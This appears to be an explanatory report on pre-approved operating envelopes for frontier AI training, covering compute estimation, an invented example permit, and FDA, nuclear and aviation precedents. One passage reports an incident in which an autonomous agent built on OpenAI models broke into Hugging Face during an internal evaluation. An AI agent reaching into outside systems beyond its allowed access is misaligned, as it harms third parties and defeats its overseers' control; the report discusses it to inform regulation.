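# Pre-approved operating envelopes for AI training: setting the limits, checking them and keeping them valid

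## What is a pre-approved operating envelope for AI training?

A pre-approved operating envelope for AI training is a written set of limits within which a developer may train AI models without asking permission for each run. The limits can cover the computing power used to train a model, the training methods, the abilities of the finished model and the safeguards around the work. An approver, such as a government agency, examines the limits once and accepts them for a stated period. During that period the developer may start any run that stays within the limits, but needs a new decision before starting one that would exceed them. Engineers use the term similarly for the range of speeds, loads and temperatures at which a machine may safely run.

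Pre-approved operating envelopes matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current AI capabilities, because their developers often cannot predict what a new one will be able to do.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers first choose an architecture, an arrangement of a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, and gather a huge body of text, code and other data. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. Software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the developer has a base model that has broad knowledge but tends not to follow instructions.

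Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller sets of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it according to a score. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. The developer then deploys the model, making it available to users.

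In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats pretraining as the step that creates a model's abilities and the later steps as ways of drawing them out, though he concedes that newer methods blur this distinction. This matters when drafting a permit because a limit on pretraining alone doesn't restrict how much the developer may improve the same base model afterwards.

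All these stages consist of arithmetic on chips, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into a model. FLOP/s, operations per second, is the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total with the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the reading on the speedometer. The sum is simple:

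*training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds of training × share of peak speed reached*

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs 1.9×10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Training a frontier model takes far more. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. If the chips averaged 40% of peak speed, the training run used roughly 2.6×10^25 FLOP.

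### Threshold, licence and envelope

A figure in FLOP can appear in several kinds of rule, and readers easily take one for another.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some duty begins. Under the EU AI Act, for example, developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls such a number "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and Heim and Koessler take the same view. No regulator has looked at a model below the threshold, so the model has not passed any test. A developer above the threshold may normally carry on, with more obligations. Some drafts, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), use FLOP figures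 as outright caps.

To license a training run, the regulator studies the developer's plan and grants permission for that model only. The nearest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), firms would submit pre-development plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence and obtain its final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that companies would also need authorisation to develop qualifying advanced models. Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the company instead of the run. Under her plan, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies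 would hold federal charters that need reapproval every ten years.

With an envelope, the approver decides on a whole class of runs before the developer has designed most of them. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2×10^25 FLOP. If the law contains only a threshold at 10^25, the developer reports the model and takes on the extra duties. If the law requires a licence, the developer applies and waits. If the developer holds an envelope that allows up to 3×10^25 FLOP, it can begin at once, provided the run meets every other term. The approver has more to justify than under a threshold or a licence, because it must defend the claim that every run inside the limits is acceptable.

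In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed an early design with two limits, a lower "Frontier" threshold and a higher "Horizon" threshold, both measured by the amount of computation behind a model. Below the Frontier threshold, developers could train a model first and evaluate it afterwards, provided they did so before its outputs reached people or vulnerable computer systems. Above the Frontier threshold, government or international inspectors would have to oversee the training run. They would test the model for dangerous abilities at several points during the run and could pause it if the precautions looked inadequate. Runs above the Horizon threshold would be forbidden unless a supermajority of an expert board and all the international parties agreed to an exception.

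He also counted the computation used to train any earlier model that served as the base or generated training data, which would stop a developer from splitting one large run into several small ones. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on an explicit schedule, and a rapid formal procedure would lower them when someone discovered a more efficient way to train. The zone below the Frontier threshold resembles an envelope because work there needs no individual permission. But the zone is open to everybody and is defined by little more than one quantity, whereas an approver would grant an envelope to a named developer and attach several conditions.

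No law in force appears to grant such a permit for frontier AI. The EU requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to report, test and protect them, but it does not approve training runs in advance. In the United States, the accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, and the Sanders–Casar bill is still in committee. Other pending bills have different aims. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two of them. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, and the FRONTIER Act concerns risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reports. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January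 2027 and are likely to press for frontier legislation, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

### What an envelope can limit

The easiest terms to write concern inputs: total compute, the number and type of chips, the site, and the data. A developer can estimate compute from its plans before training begins, which Heim and Koessler count among the main advantages of compute as a regulatory measure. But inputs are only an indirect indicator of potential harm, because two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

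Much of that difference comes from training methods, so an envelope can also list the techniques it covers. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A permit based only on pretraining compute would have missed nearly all of that progress.

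Limits on outputs apply to the model itself. They might rule out a certain level of skill at hacking or designing pathogens, or set a bound on general ability. These limits relate most directly to the harm that worries the approver, but the developer cannot test for them until there is a model. In practice, an output limit therefore works as a stopping rule, where the developer tests the model at intervals during training and halts when it reaches the limit.

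The remaining terms govern how the work is done, such as security for the model's parameters, monitoring, reports to the approver and an expiry date. A developer could stay within every input and output limit and still breach one of these terms, for example by connecting an unfinished model to outside systems.

### Why approve in advance, and why it is difficult

An envelope would give developers speed and predictability. They commit money to chips and data centres long before a run starts, and with an envelope they would know which runs they can count on being allowed. Run-by-run approval would burden post-training most. Heim and Koessler point out that developers fine-tune the same pretrained model many times, and that downstream companies often do so too. Under a strict licence, each round of fine-tuning could require another application.

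An envelope would leave the approver with fewer reviews to carry out, which matters because reviewers are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed US framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. The centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that the centre's staff and tools kept pace with the industry. With an envelope, such an agency could carry out one long examination and then review only the runs that fall outside the limits. The drawback is that a mistake in an envelope affects every run that relies on it, rather than the single run a mistaken licence would let through.

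Mistakes are also more likely because the approval comes before anyone has seen the model. A model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, so developers can forecast it, but its abilities improve less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Pachocki reports similar surprises at the current frontier, where new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared at levels of prediction error that nobody had singled out in advance. An approver can respond by setting the limits well below the region where it suspects danger, or by demanding a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the activity is acceptably safe, but both require it to reason about models that have not yet been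 trained.

### An example envelope

The permit below is an invented example. The following sections apply their rules to its numbers.

| Kind of limit | Term of the example envelope (invented) |
|---|---|
| Input | Total training compute of at most 3×10^25 FLOP per model, post-training and RL included |
| Input | One registered cluster of 20,000 H100-class chips |
| Method | Listed training methods only |
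| Output | Log-perplexity no lower than 0.85 on a fixed held-out dataset |
| Output | No "High" cyber or biological capability |
| Condition | No live internet access during training |
| Condition | Expiry after 12 months |

On the estimate above, the compute limit allows slightly more than one training run of GPT-4's size. The limit includes post-training, which Heim and Koessler advised against in 2024 because fine-tuning, they argued, usually adds only about 1% to pretraining compute and is impractical to measure each time. But they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Under the example envelope, a developer that uses 2.8×10^25 FLOP for pretraining has 2×10^24 left for post-training.

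The cluster is large for that budget. Nvidia's H100 is about three times as good as its predecessor, the A100, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer, so 20,000 H100s have a combined peak of about 1.9×10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% of peak, they would use up the 3×10^25 FLOP in about 46 days and could complete almost eight runs of the maximum size in the 12 months before expiry. An inspector knows where to look once the cluster is registered, but registration does not keep any single model under the limit.

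Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that its developer kept out of the training data:

*log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N tokens, of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)*

A lower loss means a more capable model, so the term "no lower than 0.85" limits ability. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.85 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 43%. On OpenAI's main evaluation dataset, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking mathematical results. The invented limit lies between GPT-4's score and the scores at which those abilities appeared. It is meaningful only for a fixed dataset, because the same model scores differently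 on different text. OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase, and the example assumes a dataset that gives comparable scores.

Even then, the limit would allow a lot. thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4 in pretraining, although the two models came almost three years apart. If so, a floor of 0.85 would probably have admitted both. The example therefore has a separate capability term. "High" is a level on OpenAI's scale of dangerous abilities at which the company requires additional safeguards.

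The ban on live internet access responds to a breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which an autonomous agent built on its models broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast reports that the breach began during an internal evaluation. A condition that applies "during training" might not cover such a test, so the drafter of a real permit would have to say whether the ban covers evaluations between training steps.

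## How do other industries approve changes in advance?

Some regulators already let a company change an approved product or plant without asking each time, provided the change stays within terms they accepted beforehand. Three American schemes do this for AI-enabled medical devices, nuclear power plants and aircraft. None governs the training of frontier models, but each has rules for which changes a company may make alone and what happens when a change falls outside the terms.

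### Medical devices that contain AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device before its maker may sell it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency judges the device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that wants to change it significantly must generally file a new application. This is a poor fit for machine-learning software, which the maker can improve by retraining whenever new data arrive. The FDA therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress made it law for all kinds of device in December 2022. The maker submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker may carry out the planned changes without a new application.

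The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the device should reach after it. The FDA asks for a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include improving accuracy by retraining on new data, making the device compatible with another make of scanner, and using it for a particular group within the already approved patient population. The maker also states how often it will update the device and whether people or software will make the changes. The FDA suggests limiting the range of automatic updates.

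The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker should keep test data separate from training data and fix the pass mark in advance. It should compare the changed device with both the original version and the latest one. If the device fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) describes an exception that lets the maker test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. The maker does that analysis itself, so it could judge the failure generously.

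The *impact assessment* describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and the combined effect of making them all.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the device identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the device correctly clears) stay above set levels. The maker retrains the software, finds that it processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, and may release it. To use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, the maker must apply again, because the plan does not include that change and the new dose could affect safety.

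A plan cannot change the device's intended use. The FDA also rules out most changes to the indications for use (the condition and patients the device is for) because it would find them difficult to assess in advance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who reviewed the August 2025 edition of the guidance, stress that the maker must carry out covered changes exactly as authorised. Releasing a significant change in breach of the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA may seize it or seek an injunction. The plan is also tied to the version of the device that the FDA reviewed, so after a significant change outside the plan, the maker must resubmit the plan with the modified device.

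Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, has been through one such update. It analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Version 1 used only the scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2, which adds a second neural network of a different design and also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

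On the same 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The gains were too small to establish that version 2 is better. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, which excludes a fall of 10 points. Some of the authors work for IMVARIA. They tested version 2 on the same patients version 1 had passed on, so the result is weaker evidence about patients elsewhere.

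A margin of 10 points is wide when sensitivity starts at 41%. If the maker compared each version only with the one before it, three updates could each lose 10 points and still pass, leaving sensitivity at 11%. The fixed target of 30% and the comparison with the original device prevent this. An AI training permit that allowed each model to be slightly riskier than the last would need a similar fixed point of comparison.

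Few medical device makers have used predetermined change control plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices, but from a much smaller sample. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a plan takes substantial work before authorisation and may not make later changes any faster. An AI developer could face the same trade-off, but would gain more from a plan if it otherwise needed a separate licence for every training run.

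### Nuclear power plants

To get a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the operator of an American nuclear plant writes a safety analysis report. It describes the plant, the accidents that could happen and the calculations showing that the plant would withstand them. The licence contains technical specifications, which are operating limits and conditions that come from this analysis. In an example from the NRC, a safety analysis assumes a maximum reactor coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specifications set that as the limit.

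eCFR's *Technical specifications*, the online text of the federal rule 10 CFR 50.36, combines several kinds of limit. A *safety limit* applies to a quantity such as pressure and protects the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. If the plant exceeds one, the operator must shut down the reactor and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. Automatic equipment has to act earlier, at a setting that corrects the problem before the plant reaches the safety limit. A *limiting condition for operation* is the minimum level of working equipment. An NRC letter from 1980 explains that these conditions generally require every backup component of a safety system to be in working order, so that a single failure cannot disable the system. Operators must also test and calibrate their equipment.

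When a plant fails a limiting condition, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the specifications permit. The federal rule leaves the deadlines to each plant's specifications. Typically, an operator that loses one of two emergency diesel generators has 72 hours to repair it. An operator that misses that deadline must have the reactor in hot standby within 6 hours and in cold shutdown within 36. The operator and the NRC settle these deadlines before a fault puts anyone under pressure to keep the plant running.

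The example envelope could use this arrangement. Its log-perplexity floor of 0.85 would be the safety limit, and software would halt training earlier, at a higher value of, say, 0.87. The permit would also state how many hours a developer can take to restore a failed monitoring system before having to pause the run.

Operators also modify their plants, and a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines when they need permission. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator may alter the plant or its procedures, or run a test that the safety analysis report does not describe, if the technical specifications can stay as they are and none of eight criteria applies. It must obtain a licence amendment first if the change would:

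1. make an accident that the report analyses more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
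7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety analysis.

The operator applies these criteria itself, but it must write down its reasons and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months. The NRC added the words "more than minimally" when it rewrote the rule (Federal Register, 1999). Before then, an operator could need approval for any increase in the probability of an accident.

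The criterion on methods of evaluation prevents an operator from making a doubtful change look acceptable by choosing a more favourable calculation. An AI developer could similarly move a model's result from 0.84 to 0.86 under the example envelope by replacing the held-out dataset with harder text, without changing the model.

### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Manufacturers often keep the same certificate for decades and amend it for new versions. eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. Almost every other change is major. The FAA says the manufacturer decides whether a change is minor or major, and certain manufacturers may approve minor changes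 before they send the agency any data. For a major change, the manufacturer must supply the data and show that the altered design complies with the regulations.

A changed aircraft design must normally meet the standards in force on the date of the application. The manufacturer may use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, for parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect, and where the newer standards would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if it does not keep the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the certification no longer hold. The FAA also considers earlier changes to the design, because otherwise a manufacturer could turn an old design into a new one through a series of changes that each looked small. *AC 21 101 1B* (2022), the FAA's guidance on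 changed products, has a section on these cumulative effects.

Even so, the system failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which affected its handling when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. On each flight the software relied on a single sensor. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and follow an existing procedure. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the stabiliser each time it activated, from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

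In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement in a simulator but had not simulated the sensor failure that caused it. The test pilots therefore never faced the multiple warnings that the crews did. The FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months.

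Invalid assumptions were already a reason to apply current standards under the regulations, but that rule helps only if somebody tests the assumptions. The FAA has since singled out aircraft whose handling would not meet the regulations without added flight-control software.

Approvers of AI training would rely on assumptions too. For instance, an approver who followed Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to leave post-training out of the compute limit would have had to reconsider as reinforcement learning became more important. If a permit lists its main assumptions beside its limits, the developer and the approver at least know what to recheck.

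### What advance approval depends on

The three schemes rest on conditions that frontier training meets only in part.

Regulators can measure the hazard, or something closely tied to it. The pressure inside a reactor directly affects whether its barriers will hold. Under Part 53, another set of NRC rules in the eCFR, specifications also limit the amount of radioactive material in the reactor, which bounds how much could escape. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues could check Fibresolve's answers against diagnoses that drew on surgical tissue from 94.7% of patients. AI developers can measure compute and log-perplexity very precisely, but neither measures harm, and developers can't test for dangerous skills until they have a model.

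Engineers in the older industries also have tested models of how things fail. The NRC can ask whether a change creates a different type of accident because the safety analysis report lists the known types. Frontier developers have no comparable list tested over decades. An approver writing a permit in 2025 might well have left out an accident like the Hugging Face breach. If every larger model might do something its predecessors could not, a developer could rarely rule out a new type of accident. A developer who applied the nuclear criteria faithfully would then have to go back for approval before almost every ambitious run, and the envelope would save little time.

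The medical and nuclear schemes also need a stable baseline. A device maker tests its update against the original device, and a plant operator compares a modification with the plant described in its safety analysis report. A developer that trains a new frontier model may change the architecture, data and training method together, which leaves no unmodified version for comparison. New abilities can also appear unexpectedly, so even an earlier model trained under the same permit is a poor guide to the next one.

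Lastly, regulators learn from a record of operation. The United States has more than 90 commercial reactors, and each adds a year of experience annually. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI-enabled devices between 1995 and June 2026. The example envelope allows about eight runs of the maximum size before it expires. Suppose that all eight pass without a serious incident, and that the runs are independent and equally risky. The highest failure rate per run that is still consistent with this record, at 95% confidence, is:

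*1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31*

Eight safe runs would therefore rule out only failure rates above about 31%. In practice the runs would not be equally risky, since a developer usually wants the next model to be more capable than the last. Waiting for a longer record also gives a hidden flaw more time to cause harm. The MAX had been in service for about 17 months before the first crash revealed the flaw.

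### Why the medical scheme's narrow task matters

The FDA already approves changes to learned software in advance. Its scheme covers generative AI and devices that keep learning after sale, although FDA officials had no specific advice on generative AI and told makers to consult the agency first. The FDA also allows substantial changes inside the software. For example, Fibresolve's maker added a new network and three new inputs under its plan. The EU AI Act similarly allows for changes that the provider of a high-risk system has determined in advance.

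The FDA could accept such a large change because Fibresolve's task is so narrow. Whatever happens inside the model, it answers one question about one disease, and its maker can count the cases it misses and the false alarms it raises. A frontier model writes text and code and can act on other computer systems, so a good result on one test leaves most of its possible behaviour unexamined. The FDA declines to approve new intended uses in advance. A new ability in a general-purpose model resembles a new use, except that the developer may not have intended it.

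The FDA also controls the release of an update, not the training. If a retrained version fails its test, the maker can discard it before any patient is exposed. This works because an unreleased version of Fibresolve can't harm anyone. A frontier model may be dangerous before release, as in the Hugging Face breach, so a test between training and release could come too late.

The medical precedent is therefore most useful for fine-tuning a model for a fixed task when the approver has already examined the original model and can compare the new version with it. An approver could write a plan for that work much as the FDA does. For a new pretraining run of up to 3×10^25 FLOP, there would be no original model to compare against and no single task to test, so the approver would have to rely much more on setting limits well below the level at which it expects danger.

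## How would the compute and method limits be written?

The example envelope limits training compute to 3×10^25 FLOP per model and allows "listed training methods only". Before a developer can rely on the compute limit, the developer and the approver must agree on how to estimate compute and which computation to count. The methods limit needs a list, and someone has to decide how broad each entry should be and when to change the list.

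### Estimating a run before it starts

The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. One uses the design of the model:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. The training software performs about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Suppose a developer plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. Pretraining would use:

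*6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2.4×10^25 FLOP*

Under the example envelope, the developer would have 0.6×10^25 FLOP left for post-training, including RL.

The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many developers now build sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a sparse model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token, a calculation based on the full trillion overstates its compute tenfold. A permit should therefore refer to the parameters used per token.

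The other way is the hardware formula given earlier. An H100 has a rated peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15. At 40% of peak, the 20,000 registered chips perform 8×10^18 FLOP/s, so pretraining takes:

*(2.4×10^25) ÷ (8×10^18) = 3×10^6 seconds, or about 35 days*

Using the rest of the allowance would take about nine more days. The total is 43 days instead of the earlier estimate of 46 because an H100 is slightly more than three times as fast as an A100.

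An approver can check one method against the other, but the hardware method depends heavily on the assumed share of peak speed. The European Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. An approver who applied 50% to the same 35 days would get 3×10^25 FLOP and conclude that pretraining alone had used up the limit. Requiring the developer to measure the share during the run would be safer.

The permit must also define what counts as an operation. Chips work faster with shorter numbers. An H100, for example, can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Under both rules an 8-bit operation counts in full,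 so a developer can't double its allowance by switching formats.

Even with these definitions, an estimate made before training will be somewhat wrong. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, provided the developer documents its assumptions. That margin is reasonable for a threshold that triggers extra duties but would be too loose for an upper limit, because a reported 2.4×10^25 could mean an actual 3.1×10^25. To be sure of staying under 3×10^25, the developer could report no more than 2.3×10^25, which is less than the planned pretraining run. The permit could instead treat the estimate as provisional and apply the limit to a running count of compute used.

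### What counts towards the total

The European Commission's general rule is to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It excludes evaluations, including safety tests, and exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it. The rule is sensible but does not settle every case.

One gap is that the annex does not mention failed or repeated runs. Suppose the cluster breaks down on day 20 of pretraining and the developer resumes from a copy of the model saved on day 18. The first 18 days count because the final model builds on them. The general rule seems to exclude the two lost days because they added nothing to the model. However, they used about 1.4×10^24 FLOP, nearly a quarter of the post-training allowance, and an approver might still prefer to count them to avoid arguments over which days were useful. A developer might also train three full-size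 models and keep the best. Each of the three could be dangerous, so the limit and the tests should apply to the discarded models too.

In RL, the developer may train the model on only some of its attempts at a task. Suppose the model generates ten attempts of similar length for each one used in training. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, so for each token used in training, generating the ten attempts takes about 20 operations per parameter and the training step takes 6. If the permit counts only the computation that changes the parameters, the developer can use its 0.6×10^25 FLOP to train on 5 trillion tokens of attempts. If the permit also counts generation, the developer can train on only about 1.2 trillion.

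Developers also use models to write training data for other models. When this synthetic data is private, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all of it, including data the developer discards. It doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public text. A developer could exploit this exception by publishing its own synthetic data before training on it.

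Teacher models are harder to deal with. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, and can reach a given level of ability with much less training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators account for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model this way. With a tenfold saving, a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP could match one trained from scratch with 3×10^26 FLOP. The European Commission nevertheless excludes the compute that went into the teacher, whereas davidad's 2023 proposal included it.

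A developer can merge two or more trained models by combining their parameters. The European Commission adds up the compute used to train them, so merging two models of 2×10^25 FLOP each gives a model of 4×10^25 FLOP, which is over the example limit even though neither training run was. The same rule applies when a developer starts training from an existing model's parameters, so it covers model expansion, in which the developer enlarges a trained model and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion reduces training compute by 20% to 76%.

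They also suggest counting fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, after finding a statistically significant improvement, of about 2%, once it reached 14.4%. The post-training allowance in the worked example is 25% of pretraining compute, so it would count. Heim and Koessler had argued against counting post-training, partly because the known relationships between compute and performance concern pretraining. They also thought fine-tuning used little compute, but noted one exception, a robotics model called Swift that used about twice as much compute for fine-tuning as for pretraining.

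Finally, the count can follow the model or the developer. EU law adds up compute for each model but assigns the resulting duties to companies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a developer uses its full allowance of 3×10^25 FLOP and releases the model, and another company adds 0.9×10^25. The model's total is now 3.9×10^25 FLOP, but the second company is still below the one-third threshold. An envelope binds only the developer that holds it, so the approver would have to restrict the release of the parameters or require the developer to pass the limit on to its customers.

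A per-model limit also doesn't restrict how many models the developer can train. The registered cluster could train about eight models of the maximum size in a year, so an approver worried about the total amount of experimentation would need to add an annual limit for the developer.

For the example envelope, the following wording (also invented) would settle most of these cases:

> The total for a model includes all computation that updates its parameters or generates synthetic data or RL attempts for its training, whether or not the developer keeps the results. It includes failed runs and the training compute of any model whose parameters the new model inherits. A teacher model's own total must be no more than 3×10^25 FLOP. Training after release counts towards the same total.

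### Legal thresholds in Europe and the United States

None of the compute thresholds below is a maximum.

| Rule | Compute figure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | Suggests that a model is general-purpose | In use since 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk" | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and a cost above $100 million, or 3×10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning on such a model at a cost above $10 million | Safety duties | Vetoed in 2024 |
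| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and RL | Transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

A model at the limit of the example envelope would be above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below California's threshold. The EU can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

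The European threshold has proved hard to keep current. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. The European Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update and that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. An envelope that expires after 12 months at least forces the approver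 to review its compute limit.

### Limits in proposed international agreements

Several proposed agreements go further than these laws and ban training above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds compute limits in four: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four deal mainly with verification and do not specify figures.

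| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on processing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | None |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The thresholds for a ban differ by a factor of 1,000. A model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP would be illegal under the MIRI draft and *Building the Pause Button*, but could be licensed under the other two. The registered cluster, at about 2×10^19 FLOP/s, would exceed the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* if that limit applied to the peak speed of a whole cluster, even though the training run could be licensed.

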